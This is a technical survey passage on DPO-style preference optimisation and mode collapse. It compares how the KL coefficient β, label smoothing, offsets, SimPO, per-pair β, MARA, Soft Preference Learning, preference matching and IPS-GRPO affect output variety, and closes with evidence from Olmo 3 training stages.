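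*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from its reference value. The same is true of DPO. A margin of 10 nats can come from raising the preferred response's log-probability by 10, or from lowering it by 20 and the rejected response's by 30.

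Certain labels do not always imply certain preferences, however. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied data in which the preferred response always comes from one policy, π<sup>+</sup>, and the rejected one from another, π<sup>−</sup>. Any single label is certain, but if both policies can produce both responses, each will sometimes be the winner. They prove that such data follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of log(π<sup>+</sup>/π<sup>−</sup>). With π<sup>−</sup> as the reference policy, the exact solution is

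$$\pi^*(y) \propto \left(\frac{\pi^{+}(y)}{\pi^{-}(y)^{1-\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 this is π<sup>+</sup>, and below 1 it is a sharpened version of π<sup>+</sup> that also puts less probability on responses π<sup>−</sup> tends to produce. Suppose π<sup>+</sup> gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, while π<sup>−</sup> gives each 50%. With β = 0.1, the solution gives the first response a probability of 98%. This sharpening is not caused by infinite rewards, which arise only when the sample is too small to contain the same pair in both orders.

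### Smoothed labels and offsets

Label smoothing is a simpler remedy for certain labels. It treats every label as if it had a small probability *s* of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-s)\log\sigma(\beta m) - s\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

This has the same form as the DPO loss for raters who split in the proportions 1 − *s* and *s*, so its lowest point is at a finite margin:

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

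With β = 0.1, the target is 22 nats when *s* = 0.1 and 46 nats when *s* = 0.01, both well above IPO's 5 nats. The KL coefficient matters again, since doubling β halves the target.

Smoothing treats a narrow win and a clear one alike, as does DPO. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use information about how much better the preferred response is, such as raters' scores or a classifier's output. They subtract an offset Δ inside the loss:

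$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{offset}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w) - \mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here *f* is an increasing function, usually the logarithm, and α sets the strength of the offset. An offset of Δ shifts the loss curve by Δ/β nats. At β = 0.1, an offset of 1 raises the margin for an 80% preference from 13.9 to 23.9 nats. With the logarithm, a score difference below 1 gives a negative offset, so such pairs need a smaller margin than they would under DPO. When a label is treated as certain, the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, but the margin at which the gradient becomes small now depends on the pair.

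To test the offset method, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5 and two random seeds. They looked for the models that no other model beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. All of these models came from the offset method with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% did with 7,500 pairs. In a separate test with β fixed at 0.5, raising α towards 1 increased both the reward and the divergence, much as lowering β does.

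The amount of data also affected divergence from the reference, which was about ten times as large with 10,000 pairs as with 7,500. This shows that β only loosely controls how far DPO moves the model in practice.

Developers can use an offset to counter an unwanted preference, too. People tend to prefer longer answers, and Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α points of reward for every token. The resulting loss is

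$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{length}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and α = 0.01, the loss treats one point of the reward gap as explained by length. At β = 0.1, that reduces the required margin by 10 nats.

### SimPO's margin and length normalisation

SimPO removes the reference policy from the loss. Meng and colleagues wanted training to use roughly the quantity that guides generation, which is the policy's own log-probability per token. Their loss is

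$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l) - \gamma\Big)$$

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length makes short and long responses comparable. Without the division, a long preferred response starts at a disadvantage because its log-probability is a sum over more tokens, and the model has to inflate the probability of long text to compensate. The target margin γ is the same fixed offset for every pair.

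The loss contains no KL penalty, so the β in this formula is not a KL coefficient. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These β values are far larger than DPO's usual 0.1, mostly because this loss divides log-probability by length. For two responses of 200 tokens each, β = 2 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 0.01. With γ = 1, the push to widen that difference falls to half its maximum when the preferred response's log-probability is higher by 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats in total.

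Removing length normalisation hurt performance most in their tests and led to long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral base version won 21.5% of length-corrected comparisons with the full method, 16.8% with γ at zero and 11.9% without length normalisation. Raising γ improved the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses, so a wider margin between two answers need not make the better one more probable.

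SimPO models still stayed fairly close to their starting point. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and large models' tendency to retain prior knowledge. They warn that without an explicit penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### Setting β for each batch or pair

A single β applies the same temperature to a dangerous medical error and a slightly awkward phrase. Several methods vary β instead. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, β-DPO, which sets β for each batch by comparing the batch's implicit reward margins with a running average. The value therefore depends on the batch size and on which pairs happen to be in the same batch.

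Lee and colleagues propose ε-DPO, which chooses a β for each pair. At every step it compares the current value with one slightly smaller and one slightly larger:

$$\beta^{-} = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the smaller and larger values of β are about 0.099 and 0.101. Training a model at each value would take far too much compute, so the method estimates the results from the policy's and reference's logits. For the smaller β, it uses (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference's, which exaggerates what training has changed. For the larger β, it uses (1 − ε) times the policy's logits plus ε times the reference's.

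If the log-odds in favour of the preferred response rise steadily as β falls, the method uses β<sup>−</sup> for that pair. If they fall steadily as β falls, it uses β<sup>+</sup>, and otherwise it keeps β. The average of the chosen values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. Lee and colleagues report better results than β-DPO and most other direct preference losses on general chatbot benchmarks.

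SP²DPO fixes the values before training begins. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, had three language models annotate 59,960 pairs, estimating the size of the difference in quality and their confidence in it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of the two sets β:

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size}_i \times \text{confidence}_i$$

A serious factual error that scores 0.9 for both size and confidence gets a β of about 0.25, while a stylistic difference that scores 0.2 for size and 0.5 for confidence gets 0.057. Setting β for each pair differs from weighting the pair's loss, because β also determines how quickly the pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, an effect that no fixed weight can reproduce at every margin.

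He and colleagues describe the larger β as enforcing the important pairs more strongly. This holds early in training, but in the exact solution a larger β gives a smaller margin. For an 80% preference, the factual pair would need a margin of 5.6 nats and the stylistic pair 24.3, so a fully trained model would be more confident about style than about facts. For the method to work as intended, training has to end before this second effect dominates. The method beat DPO with a tuned single β on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate for two of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

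### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. They proved that a reward written as a log-ratio can express any set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues extended the result by showing that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if they use the same reference policy, β and distribution of preferences, and if some set of finite rewards fits those preferences best. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

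The conditions are hard to meet. They fail when one response in a pair is always labelled as better, because the best-fitting rewards are then infinite. They also require the RLHF reward model to reach the best fit, but in practice developers regularise it or stop its training early.

The comparisons must also cover every response the policy can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this for IPO with three responses and data that compare only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two minimises the loss, whether the third response gets 90% of the probability or none. DPO has the same problem because its loss also depends only on probability ratios between compared responses. In RLHF, the reward model also scores the third response, though perhaps inaccurately, and the KL penalty applies to it.

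Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition on the reference policy. For every pair in the data, they require

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

When one response is preferred 80% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy ranks it first only if the reference favours the rejected response by less than 13.9 nats. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats, a policy that has reduced this gap by 15 nats has a low DPO loss but still gives the rejected response a higher probability. The pair's gradient weight has by then fallen to about a third of its initial value. Yang and colleagues therefore add a constraint that requires the policy to rank the preferred response first.

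Their claim that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in this case is harder to accept. By their own formula, the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response when the condition fails, by 6.1 nats in this example. DPO has its minimum at the same point when the labels are split 80–20. The condition determines whether this shared optimum agrees with the raters' ranking, not whether the two optima coincide.

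### Sweeps of β in trained models

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. At any given KL divergence, DPO achieved higher reward than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when that algorithm could use the true reward. The researchers tuned β only a little on harder tasks.

In 2024, Liu, Liu and Cohan tested smaller values of β in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained each of two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on about 64,000 preference pairs. The table shows the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the other response.

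| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values of β, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the 0.1 that developers had used for both model families, but going slightly lower makes the models worse, even though they rank more pairs correctly. At β = 0.1, the policies rank fewer than half the pairs correctly, although their implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference, are correct for more than 70%. DPO moved most pairs in the right direction, but often not far enough to reverse the reference's ranking. Liu and colleagues also found that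 a smaller β produces more tokens with very large changes in probability, which they suggest may cause the degeneration.

The best β depends on the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that smaller values improved the Mistral base version, despite a higher KL divergence. In some other settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct, a value as large as 10 worked better. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference policy may have little benefit.

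When Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on dialogue and summarisation with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, smaller values also gave longer answers. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the training data, even though the preferred dialogue responses in that data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7.

Length did not explain the whole effect of β. With the length penalty, models trained at small β wrote answers about as long as those of models trained at β = 0.5, but they were still further from the reference model and won more comparisons, by close to 20 percentage points on dialogue and 15 on summarisation. When a sweep reports only raw win rates, some of the gain may therefore come from longer answers rather than better ones, especially because GPT-4, the judge here, tends to favour length.

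These 2024 sweeps measured quality, length and distance from the reference, but not entropy. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) varied β from 0.2 to 0.02 and reported the entropy of a distribution that describes the update from the reference to the trained policy. This entropy did not rise or fall steadily with β on either of two datasets, and we can infer little from it about how varied the model's answers are.

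*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured next-token entropy at each stage in the training of Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral 7B. Over 200 questions, the average was 1.18 for the base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, so DPO removed about a quarter of the entropy that remained after SFT. Zephyr's developers used a β of 0.1, and a comparison at one setting cannot isolate the effect of β.

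## The view that the objective itself asks for a narrow model

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that successful training should often produce mode collapse, which they call "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". At the settings developers commonly use, the target distribution is itself narrow, so better optimisation or more computing power would only bring the model closer to it. If this argument is right, developers who want varied answers have to change the objective.

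### How a target becomes narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal when every high-reward response has a high probability. In the target distribution, the odds between two responses depend on their rewards and reference probabilities, and a large enough difference in either can stop the target from being multimodal.

When β is small, a slight difference in reward is enough to make the target narrow. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two good answers with equal reference probability gives odds of *e*<sup>100</sup> to one. The target is just as narrow if the gap is only noise in the reward model, but the answer it favors is then arbitrary. An entropy bonus of the same weight, used in place of the KL penalty, would give the same odds.

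Equal rewards, which are common in RLVR, cause a different problem, because the target policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, a smaller β takes probability away from wrong answers but leaves that 15-to-1 ratio unchanged. Better exploration would not change the ratio either, because it is part of the target.

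The objective does not add variety among equally rewarded correct answers, but it does not reduce it either. If that variety falls during training with a KL penalty, something other than the objective must be the cause.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which response wins. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small policy that chooses among 100 tokens, in which two groups of tokens earn high rewards. One group earns 0.75 and has a log-probability of about −4.05 per token under the reference policy. The other earns 1.0 but has a log-probability of about −5.95. The target gives them equal probability when

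$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.75}{-4.05 + 5.95} \approx 0.132$$

| β | Odds in the target distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the lower-reward token |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower-reward token |
| 0.132 | even |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the higher-reward token |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion to 1 for the higher-reward token |

The trained policy's preference switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. The odds stay within two to one only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. Other prompts would have different reward gaps and reference probabilities, so no single β could balance the good answers for every prompt.

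### Nonzero probability and coverage

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them, and apply a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both. They prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the target policy does too, since an exponential is never zero.

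The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little when β is small. In the 80–20 example with β = 0.1, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million. A user would have to ask the question about 730,000 times to have an even chance of seeing it.

The formula also shows that this guarantee weakens as β shrinks. If the best response has a reward Δ higher than another response, the other response's probability under the target is at least *e*<sup>−Δ/β</sup> times its reference probability. For a reward gap of one point, this minimum is 37% of the reference probability at β = 1, but only 0.005% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the factor is *e*<sup>−1000</sup>. A multimodal target has to make good responses likely, and a nonzero probability doesn't ensure that. The objection is therefore partly justified at large β, and Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates on the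 best responses as the coefficient approaches zero.

### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target gives all good responses the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled responses:

1. Choose a reward threshold for a good response. This can be a fixed value or an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.
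2. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, *z*.
3. Replace the reward of every good response *y* with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The added term cancels the differences in probability that the reference policy assigns to good responses. Suppose the reference policy assigns 90% probability to one correct answer and 10% to another. At β = 0.01, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.01 × log 9, or about 0.022. This bonus multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by nine, so the two are equally likely in the target distribution. The method doesn't need a separate measure of how different two responses are.

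To test it, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. With an ordinary KL penalty and β between 0.001 and 0.03, most runs learned to earn nearly full reward, but all except one ended up giving only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

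The result supports the remedy more clearly than the diagnosis. Since 1 and 2 earned the same reward, the target kept them in the starting model's proportions. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was already more likely than 2 under the starting model. The others settled on 2. The target could not have caused this, because it also gave 1 the higher probability, so training itself must have contributed to the collapse.

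GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. They then sampled ten responses to each of a set of creative questions and scored them with a different reward model. In the table, RLOO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm they added MARA to.

| | Reward | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
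| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| RLOO with MARA | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 4.1 |

The number of distinct kinds has a standard error of about 0.24, so MARA's advantage on that measure could be due to chance. A version with the KL penalty in the opposite direction did better, with 4.6 kinds and a reward of 1.60. Ordinary training had little effect on the number of kinds in this test, so MARA had little to correct. Embedding distance fell with every method.

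The third test used a model that writes chemical formulas for possible drugs. Researchers in this field want to find many different good molecules with a limited number of expensive evaluations. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm for this purpose, raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one. But with double the weight on the reward, MARA found fewer of these molecules than REINVENT on the harder task, 5,353 against 5,544.

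MARA equalises the probabilities of exact texts, but not necessarily those of the ideas they express. If one idea has a hundred acceptable wordings and another has ten, a target that gives every wording the same probability makes the first idea ten times as likely as the second.

### Majorities and Soft Preference Learning

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* extends its argument about the amplification of majorities from opinions to wording and problem solving.

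Suppose raters prefer one of two synonyms 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the target policy would use the favoured word 88% of the time if the starting model had no preference. In a response with 20 such independent choices, the target policy would pick the favoured word all 20 times in 8% of responses, compared with about six in a million for a writer who followed the raters' split. Weak preferences about words could add up to a recognisable house style.

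Raters might prefer a geometric proof to one that uses coordinates 60% of the time. If a hard problem can only be solved with coordinates, a model that has learned to favour geometric proofs can fail on every attempt.

The paper blames the KL penalty for the loss of variety, but removing the penalty would make the target narrower still. The trouble is that the weight on entropy is too low to balance the reward. The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), uses the objective with separate weights for entropy (α) and cross-entropy (β). Its version of the DPO loss is

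$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPL}} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

With α equal to β, this is ordinary DPO. Raising α lets the policy fit the same preferences with smaller log-odds. At α = 1, the target matches the raters' split, apart from a remaining pull towards the reference. If β = 0.1 and the reference favours the majority's answer by 99 to 1, that pull multiplies the raters' odds by 99<sup>0.1</sup>, about 1.6. An 80–20 split then becomes 86–14.

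The sequence-level temperature α/β keeps whole responses in the same order of probability as in the DPO target, unlike a token-by-token sampling temperature. Raising the sampling temperature makes errors more likely at every token, and one strange word can spoil the rest of a response. When the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but one story turned into fragments of computer code. An SPL model with α/β set to 2 produced more varied stories with far fewer such errors.

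The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of chat responses, with β at 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They compared SPL with a DPO model sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured variety by embedding distance and by a language model's ratings of logical disagreement and content diversity. They measured quality by success on a chat benchmark, the score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy with the reference policy. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. On six, it also beat DPO with three sampling methods that exclude improbable tokens.

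With β at 0.1, the raters' split corresponds to a ratio of 10, but the best results came from lower ratios. *Diverse Preference Learning* suggests noisy labels may be the reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in this dataset, and much of that may be random error. If so, some sharpening works like a majority vote, removing mistakes along with minority views.

**Mathematics.** The researchers trained a second set of models on about 200,000 chat and reasoning comparisons, again with β at 0.1. They drew 128 answers to each of 200 problems from two mathematics datasets and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct (pass@128). DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard grade-school problems, SPL beat DPO by 10% and beat DPO with a raised sampling temperature by 4%. SPL matched DPO's 128-answer result with 84 answers. The hard group contained only some of the 200 problems,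 so a few problems may account for these differences.

Variety is more useful when a model can make many attempts, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. If greater variety raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.5% to 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from 47% to 72%. If the same change lowers the chance on an easy problem from 60% to 40%, success within 128 attempts remains almost certain. A user who wants a single answer would notice only the loss on the easy problem.

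**Calibration.** The third experiment measured the probabilities these models assigned to multiple-choice answers in MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. DPO made calibration worse than in the starting SFT model. As α/β rose, calibration soon became better than the SFT model's, and ratios slightly above 1 also gave higher accuracy than DPO. Each answer is a single letter, so an ordinary sampling temperature can also correct this overconfidence. The result therefore shows that a softer distribution helps, but not that softening the distribution over whole sequences does.

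These experiments nearly test the objective view directly, because they changed α while keeping the starting model and data the same. They show that the objective can control how varied a model becomes. They don't show how much of the original loss of variety the objective caused, because SPL also flattens the reference policy. At α = 2β, two equally rated responses with reference odds of 100 to 1 end up at 10 to 1. Some of an SPL model's variety may therefore not have been in the starting model.

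### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, choose the distribution they want and then derive an objective that produces it. For questions without a single correct answer, they want each response's probability to be proportional to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which they call preference matching. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the probabilities of any two responses are then in the same ratio as the shares of raters who prefer each one.

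To find an objective with this solution, they add an unknown function *R* of a response's probability to its reward and maximise the average of the sum. At the maximum, the quantity *r* + *R*(π) + π*R*′(π) is the same for every response. Preference matching requires *r* to equal log π plus a constant. Combining these conditions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

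The two constants don't affect the best policy, since averaging turns both into fixed amounts. The remaining term averages to the entropy, so entropy with a weight of exactly one is the only addition of this form that makes the policy match the raters.

The standard KL penalty does not match raters' preferences even at β = 1 with a perfect reward model, because the reference policy also affects the odds. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a response to which the reference gives 1% of the probability in a two-way choice. The target policy gives it 4%. If the reference gives it 99%, the target gives it 99.7%. Unlike the amplification of majorities, this distortion can favour the minority. Xiao and colleagues call its extreme form preference collapse.

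They looked for it in Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B by sampling two responses to each prompt. The reference policy usually gave almost all the probability to one of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest length may be responsible, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. This makes the test a poor way to detect whether opinions have been lost, because a long response can be improbable simply because the same view can be worded in many ways, and those wordings may still be common when taken together.

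Their pure entropy objective failed on real text, raising OPT-1.3B's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) from about 7 to 2,344. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and an entropy bonus spreads probability over all the meaningless strings unless the reward model penalises them heavily. MARA's target carries a similar risk if many strange texts pass its reward threshold.

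Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They trained Llama-2-7B on human preference data with both methods. The table shows the results at β = 1. "Mismatch" is the average KL divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences within a pair of responses.

| | Mismatch | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
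|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.1 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.6 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The new method reduced the mismatch by up to 30%, but it also more than doubled response length and lowered the reported entropy. The entropy values are probably averages per token, since the total for a 100-token response would normally be much higher. When an entropy bonus is summed over tokens, a model can increase it by writing longer responses instead of more varied ones.

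The thresholds also look like probabilities for single tokens, because hardly any response of 100 tokens would have a probability of 0.3. If the experiments applied the rule token by token, the proof for whole responses does not cover them. The experiments give only weak evidence that preference matching makes a language model more varied.

### Expected reward and IPS-GRPO

The arguments so far concern the best policy for a given objective. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, claim that maximising average reward also drives out equally good answers on the way there. They study a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and adjusts a logit for each. Under idealised gradient training, the odds between outcomes *i* and *j* change at the rate

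$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Two good outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a larger update because the policy samples it more often.

Suppose two correct answers start at 45% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the other 25%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the equation implies that the correct answers are at about 76% and 23% when wrong answers have fallen to 1%. The ratio between the correct answers has risen from 1.5 to 3.2, although any split between them would earn the same reward. The ratio grows more slowly as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero.

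Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable regardless of exploration strategy, entropy bonus or KL penalty, but their proof covers only the objective without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the exact solution is unique and keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as in the reference model, so training that reached it would not collapse onto one of them. Their argument is strongest for recipes that set the KL coefficient β to zero.

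The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its probability. The policy then learns to give each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates each probability from the outcome's frequency in a group of samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give answer A, four give answer B, and both answers are correct. Each A receives a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B receives 1/0.25, or 4. Before GRPO's usual adjustments, each answer's total reward is therefore 16. With ordinary rewards, A's total would be three times B's.

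They tested the method with Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on reasoning puzzles that each have several valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found through repeated sampling.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit a set of observations | 10% | 61% |

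These are large gains, and the GRPO runs included a KL penalty. But the comparison leaves out the model before GRPO, so it is unclear how many of the missing valid answers GRPO removed and how many the model never produced. The results also varied with the settings. On the causal puzzles, with the same limit on the scaling, IPS-GRPO found 44% of valid answers with groups of 16 samples but only 26% with groups of 32.

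In drug design, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found 5,695. On the harder task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. But REINVENT found more than 5,000 in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the harder task, which used a different protein and twice as many evaluations, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

IPS-GRPO is difficult to apply to the writing that preference training usually shapes. In a group of 16 stories, each is normally different, so each has a frequency of one in 16 and the method scales all the rewards equally. It therefore needs a rule for deciding which stories count as the same outcome. It also needs rewards with a meaningful zero, because it makes probability proportional to reward. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no such zero. If two stories had rewards of 2 and 1, adding ten points to every score would change their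 target probability ratio from 2 to 1 to 12 to 11.

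## The view that the training data narrow the model

Some researchers trace the loss of variety to the examples and preference labels that developers train on. A model trained on near-identical answers should give near-identical answers, whatever the value of β. The most detailed evidence comes from the Olmo 3 models. Other evidence is that raters tend to prefer familiar text.

### Which stage removes variety

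In an early study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured how each training stage changed the variety of next-token predictions and, separately, of finished outputs in a series of models. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

Researchers have since disagreed about which training stage narrows the model most. According to Karouzos and colleagues, different researchers attribute this to the reward step for creative tasks, DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA drew answers that all had much the same meaning. A stage can seem to have little effect on variety because its data were varied,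 or because an earlier stage had already removed most of the variety.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from the same base model through one of three training lines:

- **Think** models reason before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, then RLVR without a KL penalty.
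- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of RLVR follow.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. Developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

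The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, at a sampling temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
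| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's 38% is the net loss after two rounds of SFT. The first, on the Think data, removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the second restored 24 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence for the data view, because the same method lowered variety with one dataset and raised it with another. However, the second round started from a model that had already narrowed, so the wider range of sources may not explain the whole recovery.

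DPO reduced the variety of the Think models' responses only slightly, perhaps because little variety remained. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a policy has already narrowed, the preferred and rejected responses both resemble its usual answer, so DPO's gradient is small. The pattern varies by task, though. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078.

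The Think and Instruct lines ended with almost the same amount of variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how far. However, the two lines share their first round of SFT and their reinforcement learning method, which could also explain the similarity. Karouzos and colleagues expect broader data to slow the loss of variety, though no line used broad data from the start, and they think preventing the loss may require a different algorithm.

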